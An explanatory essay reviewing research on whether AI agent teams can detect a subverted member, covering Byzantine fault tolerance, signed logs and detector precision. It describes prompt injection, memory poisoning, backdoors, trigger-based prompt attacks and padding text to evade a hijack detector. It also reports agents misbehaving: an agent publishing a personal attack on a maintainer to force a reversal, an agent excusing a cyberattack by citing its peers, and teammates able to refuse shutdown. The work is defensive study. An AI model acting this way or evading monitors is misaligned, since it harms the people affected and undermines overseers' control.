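# Can AI agents reliably notice that a teammate has been subverted?

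## What noticing a subverted teammate involves

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. It reads its instructions and whatever has arrived since its last turn, chooses an action such as running a command or editing a file, looks at the result, and continues until the task is finished. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, also counts communicating with other agents as an action. Researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, define a team as agents that have different roles, communicate, and pursue a common goal.

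A typical coding team, from *Aligning AI Teams* by Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), has one project manager and eight coders, all running on the same model. The manager reads the task, explores the codebase, splits the job into eight modules and assigns one to each coder. The coders write and edit files in a workspace that all nine agents can read. In one variant they also share a group chat. One of their jobs was to write a program that uses intensive-care patients' clinical records to decide whom to treat for sepsis. Commercial tools organize agents in much the same way. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes an experimental feature of its programming tool, Claude Code, in which a lead session can start teammates that share a task list and write to one another's mailboxes.

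All nine agents on the sepsis project were cooperative. Suppose one coder had turned against the project and its module silently dropped some patients' records. Would any of the other eight agents notice, and what would happen if one did?

### How a member comes to work against its team

An attacker can subvert an agent without direct access to it. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in something the agent will read, such as a web page or the output of a tool, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. A coding agent that looks up documentation could pick up an instruction to copy the project's passwords to an outside server. Attackers can also plant instructions in the descriptions of tools. Chu describes malicious tool servers that hide instructions there and that an agent cannot tell from legitimate ones.

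Memory poisoning can delay an attack's effects, because an agent that keeps notes between sessions can store a malicious entry and act on it weeks later in unrelated work. Chu points out that there may be no detectable anomaly at either point. One attack in Chu's survey, MINJA, got its entries into an agent's memory 98.2% of the time using only ordinary queries. If several agents share a memory, one malicious entry can reach all of them.

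Other kinds of subversion sit inside the agent from the start. A backdoor is a behaviour trained into the model's weights that stays dormant until a trigger appears. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey, cites a 2024 finding that backdoors can persist through standard safety training, particularly in larger models. The system prompt, the standing instructions an operator gives an agent, is an easier target because changing it takes no training. *Conjunctive Prompt Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes attacks that alter a hidden prompt template in one agent without changing the model's weights. The template causes harm only when the user's request contains a matching trigger, and the template and the trigger each look harmless alone.

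Some agents go wrong without an attacker. Anthropic (2026) describes an autonomous agent, running on software called OpenClaw, that had offered a code change to the plotting library matplotlib. When a human maintainer rejected the change, the agent published a personal attack on the maintainer to force a reversal. Peers can also influence an agent to behave badly. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* mentions an agent that justified continuing a cyberattack by pointing to what its peers had done.

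A coder that is merely bad at its job has not been subverted, even if it misreads a date format and accidentally loses as many patients as the saboteur did. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems, counts a change in behaviour or accuracy as a security failure only when it violates a stated boundary or protected property. That rule works well enough for researchers, who know what they planted, but a teammate sees only the file, where sabotage and a mistake can look identical.

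An agent that resists an attack is also honest, but a crude check will flag it as subverted. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, examined recorded runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark of injection attacks. Five fixed attack phrases appeared in 99.6% of the 2,294 runs in which the attack succeeded and in 94.7% of the 4,987 in which it failed. Searching the attacked runs for those phrases would therefore flag about two failed attacks for every successful one.

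### What teammates can see

Each agent on the sepsis team runs in its own conversation with the model. The agents don't share internal reasoning or chat history, so they learn about each other only through messages and files. Claude Code separates teammates in nearly the same way. A new teammate receives the project's general instructions and an opening prompt from the lead, but not the lead's conversation history. The human user can open any teammate's transcript, which shows far more than an agent can see from the messages it receives.

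Agents from different organisations see even less of each other. A2A, a protocol for communication between agents, treats the other agent as opaque. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, a caller does not get the other agent's tools, memory, model or internal plan.

A coder can therefore usually read its colleagues' messages, their finished files, the task list and sometimes their plans, but usually not their private reasoning, system prompts or activations (the numbers inside the network as it computes). This means it would see no sign of a backdoor or a tampered system prompt until the subverted agent acted on it, but it might catch an injected instruction by happening to open the same page.

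### Five steps, each of which can fail

Before a team can stop a subverted agent, evidence must reach a teammate. That teammate must recognise the evidence, identify the right agent and report the problem. Someone must then act on the report.

Agents often never see the evidence that a teammate has been subverted. Srinivasan and colleagues observe that a coder who attends only to its own module may never run the assembled program on real data, and so never sees that patients are missing. In Claude Code, a teammate can start in a planning mode, where it must submit a plan to the lead before it edits anything. However, the software approves the plan as soon as it arrives, without the lead reviewing it, although permission checks still apply to the edits that follow. Human investigators can miss evidence too. In 2026, Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had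 broken into real outside systems during security tests, and found three. A fourth was in a set of transcripts that the search had missed.

Even when evidence of subversion reaches an agent, it may look like ordinary work. The split attacks described above exploit this, since a filter that checks one message at a time never checks the two halves together. Agents also tend to trust each other. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) describes victims that execute a malicious agent's commands because they assume that messages from peers are trustworthy. Claude Code tries to limit this by labelling each message from a peer as coming from another Claude session and not from the user.

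It is hard to tell which agent is to blame, because an honest agent can pass on the harm. Suppose the saboteur writes a false note about the record format, and an honest coder follows it and produces the code that drops the patients. The file history attributes the code to the honest coder. Yang and colleagues describe similar attacks, in which outside content passes through honest specialists to an agent with the power to act on it, and they warn that tracing the path of harm does not establish its cause. Of the 44 evaluations they audited, 20 recorded full traces of the agents' actions, and only one of those 20 reported an explicit map of which events depended on which.

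A teammate that has worked out who is responsible still has to report it, and whom it can tell depends on how the team is laid out. The sepsis coders can communicate only with the manager unless someone adds a group chat, so a subverted manager would receive every complaint about itself. The teammate may also keep quiet. For this reason, Srinivasan and colleagues treat discovering a harm and acting on it as separate stages, and count the runs in which an agent saw the harm and then ignored it, explained it away or left it to someone else.

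A lead in Claude Code can ask a teammate to shut down, but the teammate may refuse and give its reasons. The human user can stop it outright, though the damage may remain even then. Yang and colleagues distinguish containment from recovery because removing a subverted teammate does not clean up the memories, files, credentials and delegated powers it has already touched. They add that researchers have evaluated recovery less directly than prevention.

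If each of the five steps succeeds nine times in ten, independently of the others, the whole chain succeeds about 59% of the time (0.9⁵). A team can avoid some of its dependence on this chain by using Byzantine fault tolerance, which lets a group reach a correct decision despite a limited number of liars, but doesn't identify or remove them.

### How often an accusation is right

Three numbers describe how well anyone spots subversion. The detection rate is the share of harmful acts (or subverted agents) that get a flag. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless acts, or honest agents, that get one. Precision is the share of flags that are right. It depends on the other two and also on how common harm is to begin with. Writing D for the detection rate, F for the false alarm rate and p for the share of cases that are harmful,

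precision = pD / (pD + (1 − p)F).

Take 1,000 messages in the team's group chat, one of them harmful, and a teammate with a detection rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 5%. Those sound like good figures. The expected counts are:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Harmless | 49.95 | 949.05 | 999 |
| Total | 50.85 | 949.15 | 1,000 |

Of about 51 flags, fewer than 2% are correct. Even a 100% detection rate would leave precision just under 2%, so a large improvement has to come from reducing false alarms. For half the flags to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to drop from 5% to about 0.09%, or one false alarm in about 1,100 harmless messages.

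Axelsson (1999) made this argument about ordinary computer networks in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. Axelsson assumed a small site with a million log records a day, 20 of which came from intrusions. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false alarm rate of one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be genuine. At a rate of one in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms would be genuine. Axelsson worried that the security officer would soon learn to ignore the alarms. An agent or a manager that receives fifty false complaints for each real one has the same reason to stop reading them.

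The share of accusations that are correct depends heavily on whether the error rates apply to messages or to agents. If the same 90% detection rate and 5% false-alarm rate apply to each agent, about 69% of accusations are correct in a team of nine known to contain one traitor. If only one team in a hundred contains a traitor, that share falls back to about 2%, and about 37% of the wholly honest teams accuse at least one member, assuming the errors are independent.

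Most tests resemble the team with the known traitor. Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations of detectors that read agents' records and found that attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test cases. They then calculated how precise such detectors would be if 2% of sessions were hijacked. One statistical detector had ranked hijacked sessions above harmless ones 88% of the time, but its precision would be 7.6%, or about twelve false alerts for each true one. They also tried AlignmentCheck, a published prompt that has a language model judge whether each action serves the user's request. Running on Llama 3.3 70B, it flagged 90% of the hijacked AgentDojo runs and 17% of the harmless ones, which gives a precision of 9.6% at the same 2% rate. Using Claude Sonnet 5.5 instead raised the precision to 32%, but with the same model on another benchmark it was 5.4%.

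Detectors of honest failure also become less precise when failures are rare. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports precision of 97% to 99% on runs of which 87% had failed. One of its detectors catches 63% of failures at a 10% false alarm rate. At those rates, about a quarter of its flags would be correct if 5% of runs failed, and about 6% if 1% failed.

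Real rates may be even lower. Anthropic's three incidents in 141,000 transcripts amount to a rate of one in 47,000. A checker with a 5% false alarm rate would have raised about 7,000 false flags on those transcripts.

If teammates make mistakes independently, a second teammate with the same error rates could recheck the 51 flagged messages and raise precision from under 2% to about 24%. A third check would raise it to 85%, but the three checks together would catch only 73% of harmful messages, compared with 90% for one check. Independence is doubtful for nine copies of one model, which may misjudge the same messages.

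Attackers also adapt to detectors. When Abbasi and colleagues padded the injected text with 1,200 extra characters, the statistical detector's detection rate fell from 77% to 3%, because the detector relied on the length of the text that tools returned. They did not test whether the padded attacks still fooled the agents.

"Reliably" therefore has to mean more than a high detection rate. The false alarm rate must be low compared with how rare subversion is, and both rates must hold for tools and attacks the detector wasn't tuned on. How low the false alarm rate must be depends on what happens after a flag. A team can tolerate 2% precision if each flag leads only to a quick rereading of a file, but not if each flag gets a coder expelled. The accusation must also identify the right agent, and someone must act on it while there is still something to protect. An experiment with a traitor in every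 team can measure the detection rate, but it gives little information about how often a team with no traitor would accuse one of its own members.

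## The Byzantine generals problem and what it guarantees

The theory of Byzantine fault tolerance dates from around 1980 and takes its name from Lamport, Shostak and Pease's *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982). The paper imagines an army camped around an enemy city. Each division has its own general, the generals communicate only by messenger, and some may be traitors. The honest generals need to agree on the same plan. A simple vote doesn't work, because a traitor can send one general a vote to attack and another a vote to retreat. The honest generals then count different votes, and some may attack alone.

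Lamport and colleagues reduce this to the problem of sending a single order. A commander sends an order to several lieutenants, and anyone, including the commander, may be a traitor. A solution must meet two conditions:

- All honest lieutenants obey the same order.
- If the commander is honest, every honest lieutenant obeys the order that the commander sent.

Once a group can do this, each general takes a turn as commander and announces their own vote. Every honest general then has the same list of votes, so they all reach the same result. A few traitors can change that result only if the honest generals were almost evenly split, and Lamport and colleagues argue that in that case neither choice could be called bad.

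### Why three generals fail and four succeed

Suppose messages arrive intact, and the receiver knows who sent each one and can tell when one is missing. The sender still controls the content, so it can misreport what someone else said.

In a group of one commander and two lieutenants, one is a traitor. The commander orders Lieutenant 1 to attack, but Lieutenant 2 claims to have been told to retreat. Either Lieutenant 2 is the traitor and is lying, or the commander is the traitor and sent two different orders. Lieutenant 1 sees the same messages in both cases, so it has to act the same way. If the commander is honest, the second condition requires Lieutenant 1 to attack, so it must also attack when the commander is the traitor. By the same reasoning, Lieutenant 2 must retreat whenever the commander tells it to. A treacherous commander can therefore make one honest lieutenant attack and the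 other retreat, which breaks the first condition.

This is only a sketch, and Lamport and colleagues warn readers to distrust such informal arguments. Pease, Shostak and Lamport's *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (1980) gives the rigorous proof. Until then, people generally assumed that a three-computer system could tolerate one faulty computer.

A fourth general solves the problem. The commander sends an order to three lieutenants, each lieutenant passes on what it received to the other two, and each then obeys the majority of the three orders it has. If there is no majority, they all retreat. The table shows two cases. In the first, an honest commander orders an attack and Lieutenant 3 lies about it. In the second, the commander is the traitor and sends "retreat" to Lieutenant 3 alone.

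| Traitor | Honest lieutenant | From the commander | From the other lieutenants | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lieutenant 3 | 1 | attack | attack (2), retreat (3) | attack |
| Lieutenant 3 | 2 | attack | attack (1), retreat (3) | attack |
| Commander | 1 | attack | attack (2), retreat (3) | attack |
| Commander | 2 | attack | attack (1), retreat (3) | attack |
| Commander | 3 | retreat | attack (1), attack (2) | attack |

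The honest lieutenants attack together in both cases, and the method works for any other orders too. If the commander is honest, each honest lieutenant holds at least two true copies of the order. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are honest, and after the exchange they all hold the same three values.

Lieutenants 1 and 2 see the same thing in both cases. They know what to do, but they can't tell whether the traitor is the commander or Lieutenant 3, and comparing what they've seen wouldn't help. If they had to expel one of the two, they would be guessing.

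A group needs 3f + 1 members to cope with f traitors. If some method let 3f generals cope with f traitors, three generals could use it by each playing the parts of f generals. A single traitor among the three would control only f parts, so the method would solve the three-general problem, which has no solution. With 3f + 1 members, the relay method works if the lieutenants repeat it for f + 1 rounds in all, passing on what they heard and then what others reported hearing.

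A team of nine, like the coding team on the sepsis project, could therefore tolerate two traitors, and would need a tenth member to tolerate three. Accepting approximate agreement, such as attacks within ten minutes of each other, doesn't reduce the number of members needed. The number of messages also rises quickly. With nine members and two traitors, a single order takes 8 + 56 + 336 = 400 messages unless the members combine some of them.

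### What signatures change

The impossibility argument for three generals depends on Lieutenant 2 being able to misquote the commander. Suppose generals sign their messages, anyone can check a signature, and nobody can forge an honest general's signature or alter a signed message without detection. Lieutenant 2 can no longer invent a "retreat" order from an honest commander, because the commander never signed one.

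If a treacherous commander signs "attack" for one lieutenant and "retreat" for the other, the lieutenants exchange the orders, so each has both. They then apply a rule they set in advance, such as retreating when orders conflict, and act together. They also know who the traitor is, since only the commander could have signed both orders.

With signatures, the honest members can agree on an order no matter how many traitors there are, as long as they relay it for enough rounds. Pease and colleagues give 2f + 1 members as sufficient when f are traitors. That is also the smallest group in which the honest members outnumber f traitors in a vote.

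Signatures identify a traitor only when it contradicts itself. A commander that signs the same disastrous order for everyone leaves no contradiction to find.

### Quorums

The generals have to know when a message is missing, which on a real network means waiting a fixed time and then giving up. An attacker who slows the network can make an honest machine look silent. *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Castro and Liskov, 1999) describes a protocol that keeps decisions consistent however long messages take. It runs copies of a service, such as a file store, on several machines (the replicas) and makes them execute the same requests in the same order. The replicated file system they built was 3% slower than a standard one.

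On such a network, a group needs at least 3f + 1 replicas to tolerate f faulty ones, even with signatures. The faulty replicas may never answer, so the group has to be able to act after hearing from n − f of its n replicas. But the f silent replicas may be honest and slow, in which case f of the replicas that answered could be faulty. The n − 2f honest answers must still outnumber the f faulty ones, so n must be greater than 3f.

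The protocol acts on a request only when a quorum backs it. A quorum is any 2f + 1 of the 3f + 1 replicas. The sizes of two quorums add up to 4f + 2, but there are only 3f + 1 replicas, so the quorums share at least f + 1 members. At most f replicas are faulty, so at least one shared member is honest. An honest replica never backs two different requests for the same place in the order, so two conflicting requests can't both get a quorum.

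For f = 1, there are four replicas, A, B, C and D, and a quorum is three votes. D is faulty and tries to make some replicas record X as the tenth request and others record Y. If A, B and D vote for X, then Y can get votes only from C and D, one short of a quorum. If there were only A, B and D, and two votes were enough, A and D could pass X while B and D passed Y, because the two quorums would share only the faulty replica.

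In the full protocol, one replica acts as the primary, which numbers each request and sends it to the other three. Those three then exchange messages about what they received. When a replica has evidence that three of the four, counting the primary, agree on a request and its number, it announces a commitment. It carries out the request once it holds three matching commitments, which preserve the order of requests if the group has to replace the primary. The client then waits for two identical replies (f + 1 in general), since at least one must come from an honest replica.

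### What agreement leaves out

The honest members of such a group reach the same decision, but it can still be wrong. Lamport and colleagues point out that a faulty sensor may supply meaningless values, and that their method ensures only that every processor uses the same value. Similarly, Castro and Liskov note that a faulty client can write garbage to a shared file and the honest replicas will all store it, although access controls can limit which files the client reaches. The protocol also doesn't prevent a subverted replica from leaking whatever it holds, so quorums wouldn't stop a coder from copying the project's passwords to an outside server.

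*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent that manages a database. The agent misunderstands the name of a folder called "active" and proposes deleting its contents to free up disk space. The folder holds the only usable backups of the database. The command is valid and the agent has permission to run it, so a consensus protocol would carry it out on every machine.

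Being able to identify the traitor is a separate property, which computer scientists call accountability. *CFT-Forensics* (2023) defines a system as accountable if, whenever the group's consistency has broken down, an audit can identify at least one member that broke the protocol and provide irrefutable proof. *BFT Protocol Forensics* (2020) proves that in one protocol, when more members are faulty than it can tolerate, even the combined records of all the honest members can't prove more than one culprit guilty. Like the argument about Lieutenants 1 and 2, the proof constructs two situations with the same records but different traitors.

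### PeerReview: accusations with proof

*PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) describes a system in which machines do expose one another. Each machine, or node, logs every message it sends and receives. Each log entry includes a hash, a short fingerprint computed from that entry and the previous fingerprint, so changing an old entry changes all the later fingerprints. With every message it sends, a node includes a signed copy of its latest fingerprint, which commits it to everything in its log so far. The receiver's acknowledgement commits the receiver in the same way.

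Each node has a few other nodes as witnesses. They gather the signed fingerprints the node has given out and check them against its log, which catches a node that keeps different logs for different partners. Each witness then replays the log by starting a clean copy of the program the node is supposed to run, feeding it the logged inputs and comparing its outputs with those in the log. If the outputs differ, the signed log proves the fault, and any other node can repeat the check.

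Pooling the logs matters because a faulty node may look correct to each of its partners. Haeberlen and colleagues give the example of a server that has ten units of storage but grants five to one client and eight to another. Each grant looks proper to the client that receives it, so only someone who has both messages can see the fault.

PeerReview separates exposure, which requires proof, from suspicion, which falls on a node that doesn't respond and ends when it does. Its guarantees are:

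- If a faulty message affects an honest node, every honest node eventually exposes, or permanently suspects, at least one faulty node that had a part in sending it or passing on its effects.
- Every honest node permanently suspects a node that never acknowledges a message.
- No honest node ever exposes another honest node, or suspects it forever.

PeerReview's exposures are never false alarms, so they avoid the base-rate problem however rare faults are. PeerReview also doesn't need two thirds of the group to be honest, because one honest witness is enough to catch a faulty node. Its traffic grows with the square of the number of nodes if it must catch every fault, but far more slowly if a small chance of missing one is acceptable.

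PeerReview detects a fault only after it has affected an honest node, which is too late if the fault deleted every copy of a file. Its witnesses also can't check facts from outside the system, so a faulty weather station that reports a light breeze as a gale still produces a consistent log. And they can enforce only what the protocol requires. In a shared storage system, they can't expose a freeloader unless the rules set a minimum contribution.

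These guarantees assume that messages eventually arrive, that nobody can break the signatures or hashes, and that each witness has a reference copy of the program it is checking. That program must also be deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always produce the same outputs. Castro and Liskov require their replicas to be deterministic too.

### Signatures and the cap on traitors in a team of agents

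Signatures and tamper-evident logs work for AI agents much as they do for other programs, because ordinary software handles them. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) found that checking actions before they run and keeping tamper-evident records of them added a median of only 8.3 milliseconds of delay. Ordinary software can also relay messages and count votes, which is safer than leaving those tasks to the models. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026) reports that a single Byzantine agent was enough to make consensus among language models collapse.

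If nobody has stolen the key, a signature proves which agent sent a message, but not that the agent is honest. A coding agent that has obeyed a planted instruction still has its own key and signs its sabotage with it. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) describes a system that applies signed logs and replay to teams of language models and robots. In that system, a malicious message signed with a valid key passes the integrity checks like any other, and the record attributes it to its author. *Cryptographically Secure Agent-to-Agent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (Budzyn, Brodzik and Szczepkowski, 2026) likewise warns that an authenticated channel can't guarantee that what an agent delegates still matches the task it was authorised to do.

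The cap on traitors is harder to justify. The 3f + 1 bound guarantees nothing if more than f agents are faulty, so someone has to choose f and have a reason to believe the number of faults won't exceed it. But subversion can spread among agents. Chu describes a single compromised agent that takes over a whole network because its peers trust it.

Honest mistakes also count toward the cap on faults. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) classes agents that make errors as Byzantine, as it does attackers, because the other agents can't tell the two apart. Suppose nine agents vote on a question with a cap of two faults, and each honest agent independently gets it wrong one time in ten. With no traitor, the number of wrong votes exceeds the cap about 5% of the time. With one traitor, this rises to 19%, and with two, to 52%. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*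 (Jo and Park, 2025) handles this by assuming honest agents' errors stay within a known probability distribution, which an operator would have to establish for each kind of task.

The bound doesn't require faults to be independent. Two faults in a group of four exceed it, whatever caused them. But independence makes a small f plausible. If an attacker has an independent 5% chance of subverting each of four agents, two or more will be subverted about 1.4% of the time. If one attack works on either all four or none, that figure is 5%, the same as for a single agent, so the three extra agents add no protection.

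Castro and Liskov knew that an attacker could defeat independence, so they recommended that each replica run different software under a different administrator with a different password. The sepsis team, which has nine copies of one model, is close to the opposite. He and Yu call independence an unsafe assumption for language models that check one another's work. Without evidence to the contrary, they treat checkers from the same model family as highly correlated, even to the point of all failing together. A team could recover some independence by mixing models from different developers, but how much would have to be measured.

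### Repeatable outputs

Language models don't normally give repeatable outputs. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test that ran the same prompt 1,000 times on one model, always choosing the most likely next token (a word or piece of a word), and got 80 different outputs. Rounding makes a sum depend slightly on the order in which a computer adds the numbers, and on a model server that order can depend on how many other requests it is processing. In Castro and Liskov's protocol, honest replicas that worded an answer differently would seem to disagree. The consequence would be worse in PeerReview, where a witness would treat the difference as proof of a fault and expose an honest agent.

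Engineers can largely fix this. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a way to run models repeatably, even with random sampling, though it slows them by 34% on average. Du and Chen get exact replay by fixing the model's weights, the random seeds and the serving software, and by running replays one at a time on an otherwise idle server. For models that a company hosts, they have to rely on repeated runs and a confidence interval instead.

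Karvonen and colleagues tolerate small differences instead. When the checker uses the same random seed as the original run, over 98% of tokens match, and a systematic pattern in the mismatches can reveal that the provider ran a different model or settings. This is a statistical test with a threshold, so it again has a false alarm rate. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) avoids the problem by storing the model's responses and reusing them during replay. That reproduces a run exactly and can catch faults in the surrounding code, but it can't show whether the model produced those responses.

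Even perfect replay would miss many subverted agents. Suppose a coding agent reads a web page containing a planted instruction and obeys it. A witness that replays the log gives the same page to the same model and gets the same sabotage. The outputs match, so PeerReview would judge the agent correct. It would also miss a backdoor if the witness's reference copy of the model contained it too. Replay can detect a secretly swapped model, or a changed system prompt if the witness has the approved version.

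### A checkable notion of correct behaviour

PeerReview defines a node as correct if it behaves like the reference program. No such program exists for a coder whose job is to write a new module, because a team that already had something that produced the right code wouldn't need the coder.

Du and Chen prove a related limit on any standard that judges an agent only by its recorded messages and the inputs it acted on. If agents that follow all the rules still make honest mistakes, no such standard can both clear every rule-following agent and catch every wrong output that caused harm. Doing both would require determining whether each output was right, which amounts to solving the task.

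Narrow rules can still be checkable. The sepsis team could require every module to pass on as many patient records as it receives. Any teammate could run that check and get the same answer. It would catch a coder that dropped records, whether through malice or carelessness, but not a saboteur that kept every record and changed one lab value in each.

Explicit rules can also protect an honest agent from being framed. Du and Chen describe an attacker that issues a harmful command only when a particular harmless message arrives from its victim, and cites that message as the reason. The victim's message is a real cause of the harm, because the attacker would not have issued the command without it. Audita reports the victim as involved, but it finds an agent culpable only if the agent's own signed conduct broke a rule that the operators registered in advance.

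Du and Chen also tested false accusations, using 300 simulated robot accidents in which nobody was at fault. Audita blamed no one, while language models that read the same incidents named a culprit every time, even though the prompt allowed them to answer "none". Most of the experiments used Qwen2.5-72B, an older open model, so current models may do better. Audita also had the advantage of the simulator's written list of every agent's duties, which few coding teams could provide.

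## Tests of Byzantine fault tolerance with language model agents

Several research groups have put faulty members into teams of language models and measured how often the team still reached the right answer. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports the most optimistic result, that a team of seven can still work when six members are faulty. Under the classical bound, a team of seven can tolerate only two.

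### Six faulty agents out of seven

Zheng and colleagues gave seven agents the same question and let them exchange answers with their neighbours and revise. They varied the shape of the network. In a complete graph, every agent sees every other agent's answer. In a star, six agents see only what a central agent sends them. The questions came from GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, and XSTest, which checks whether models refuse harmless requests. From each set, the researchers picked ten questions that separated a strong model from a weak one.

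The table shows the share of correct answers across all seven agents before and after discussion, and the share of the ten questions that the group as a whole got right.

| Network | Task | Agents before | Agents after | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete graph | Maths | 62.86% | 81.43% | 90% |
| Complete graph | Safety | 27.14% | 74.29% | 80% |
| Star, faulty centre | Maths | 71.43% | 74.29% | 80% |
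| Star, faulty centre | Safety | 22.86% | 34.29% | 10% |
| Star, honest centre | Maths | 64.29% | 87.14% | 90% |
| Star, honest centre | Safety | 34.29% | 94.29% | 90% |

The honest agent's position in the star made a large difference on the safety questions. At the centre it could reach every other agent, but at the edge its answer could spread only through a faulty agent.

However, the faulty agents weren't trying to do any harm. The honest agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, and the six "malicious" ones ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, an older and weaker model, with the same instruction to be a helpful assistant. They were often right on maths. The seven agents answered ten questions each, and their starting average of 62.86% means that 44 of the 70 answers were right. Even if the honest agent got all ten right, the faulty agents got at least 34 of their 60 right. If they had always been wrong, the starting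 average would have been at most 14.29% (one in seven).

The improvement also depended on the faulty agents cooperating. After discussion, 57 of the 70 maths answers were right, so at least 47 of them came from faulty agents. Six saboteurs would have kept their wrong answers, which would have capped the average at 14.29% however well the honest agent argued.

The safety test can't show whether a team would resist a member that argued for something dangerous, although its result looks more impressive because the faulty agents started out mostly wrong and many of them changed their answers. All ten questions were harmless, such as how to choke an opponent in judo or how to kill someone in a video game, and the right response was always to help. Most mistakes were presumably unnecessary refusals, and an agent that answered every question would have scored 100%.

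### Does this beat the one-third bound?

Zheng and colleagues say that their teams often exceed the classical bound. They compare these teams with teams of "traditional agents", whose answers the researchers wrote in directly, and which could tolerate only two or three faulty members out of seven. The faulty members in the language model teams were weak models that try to answer correctly and can change their answers, whereas the faulty traditional agents had fixed wrong answers.

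The bound also addresses a different question, whether the honest members can be sure of agreeing with each other. A team with six faulty members has only one honest member, so that agreement is automatic. An agent with a maths problem can also ignore its teammates and solve it, while a general can't work out alone what the commander ordered.

Most importantly, the bound describes the worst case. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) also reports a team surviving more faults than the bound allows. It explains that beyond the bound some strong adversary may defeat the group, but this doesn't mean every adversary will. To challenge the bound, an experiment would have to give the faulty agents the best attack available, which is much stronger than anything weak models come up with themselves.

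In *Counting Moves, Weighing Voices*, Stan and Napoletano (2026) told some agents to act roughly as a deliberate liar would, by choosing a wrong answer that is easy to defend, holding on to it, and coordinating with other liars. Their teams had three members, running on Gemma 3 27B, Phi-4 and GPT-4.1 nano, and judged whether claims were true over three rounds of discussion. The liars proposed the wrong answer 87% to 100% of the time. A majority vote was right 73% of the time with no liar, 57% with one and 37% with two. Some honest members also switched to the wrong answer when the liars challenged them together.

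Even one liar in a team of three exceeds the classical bound, so the theory gave no guarantee for these teams. The results do show that the type of fault matters a great deal, since two liars in a team of three did far more damage than six weak models in a team of seven.

### Weighting answers by confidence

A team could try to limit the damage through confidence-weighted voting, which gives more weight to agents that are surer of their answers. *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025) describes earlier work that compared an ordinary vote, a vote weighted by each agent's stated confidence, and a vote weighted by stated confidence after correcting for the models' general overconfidence. The vote with corrected confidence did slightly better than the other two.

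A liar gains only a little in such a vote by claiming complete confidence. If three honest agents each report 0.7 for one answer and a liar reports 1.0 for another, the honest answer wins 2.1 to 1.0.

Zheng and colleagues use confidence differently in a method they call CP-WBFT, which measures it in one of two ways. In the simpler one, each agent writes its confidence as a number between 0 and 1 after its answer, following a written guide to what each range means.

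The other way is a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's hidden states (its internal activations) as it answers. The researchers take the activations from one layer, average them over the tokens of the answer, and compress the resulting 4,096 numbers to 256. They then train a logistic regression to predict whether the answer is right. If z is the compressed list of numbers, the confidence is

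C = σ(w·z + b),

where training sets the weights w and the constant b, and σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. On test questions, the best probes were right about 84% to 85% of the time for maths and 93% to 95% for safety.

The team then uses these confidences in two steps:

1. Each agent compares its confidence with its neighbours' and adopts the answer of a neighbour that has a higher one.
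2. The group chooses the answer whose supporters have the highest average confidence. The number of supporters matters only if there is a tie.

Suppose six honest agents in a complete graph answer 60 with a confidence of 0.9, and one liar answers 45 with a confidence of 1.0. In the first step, all six honest agents switch to 45. Even if they had all refused to switch, the second step would still have chosen 45, because 1.0 is higher than 0.9. A single liar therefore overrides any number of honest agents, unless one of them also reports 1.0. When agents report their own confidence, this rule is worse than a plain majority vote, because it can't guarantee a correct result against even one liar.

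The two methods gave very different results with six faulty agents out of seven. These are the agents' average scores before and after:

| Network | Task | Self-reported confidence | Probe on hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete graph | Maths | 70.00% → 90.00% | 14.29% → 100% |
| Complete graph | Safety | 25.71% → 30.00% | 14.29% → 100% |
| Star, faulty centre | Maths | 67.14% → 68.57% | 14.29% → 28.57% |
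| Star, faulty centre | Safety | 17.14% → 4.29% | 14.29% → 28.57% |

Self-reported confidence helped little on the safety questions, and it made the agents perform worse in the star network whose central agent was faulty, although none of the agents was lying.

The probe's starting score was exactly one in seven, so the honest agent, now Llama 3.1 8B, was right on every question and the faulty ones, running Llama 3 8B, were always wrong. That makes it a harder test than the first experiment. But the six faulty agents shared a model, a prompt and a random seed, so they probably gave nearly identical answers. If so, the probe had to choose between two answers, ten times for each task. The faulty agents also followed the rules and abandoned their answers when they saw a higher score.

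A lying agent can't raise its probe score by reporting a higher number. However, the probe needs the model's activations, which an operator can read when it runs an open-weight model on its own machines, but normally not when it uses a model through a company's interface. The operator must also control the machine that runs the probe, since an attacker who controlled it could report any score. The probe was trained on ordinary right and wrong answers, so it isn't clear that it would catch a model that deliberately gives a wrong answer.

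### One liar that claims to be certain

*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* tests the attack on self-reported confidence. It sorts agents into three types:

- Reliable agents follow the protocol and give good answers.
- Faulty agents follow the protocol but make mistakes, for instance because their model is weak.
- Adversarial agents break the protocol and may send anything, including different messages to different teammates.

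The paper calls faulty agents honest, although they count as Byzantine. By these definitions, all the "malicious" agents were honest in the experiments where six of the seven agents were faulty.

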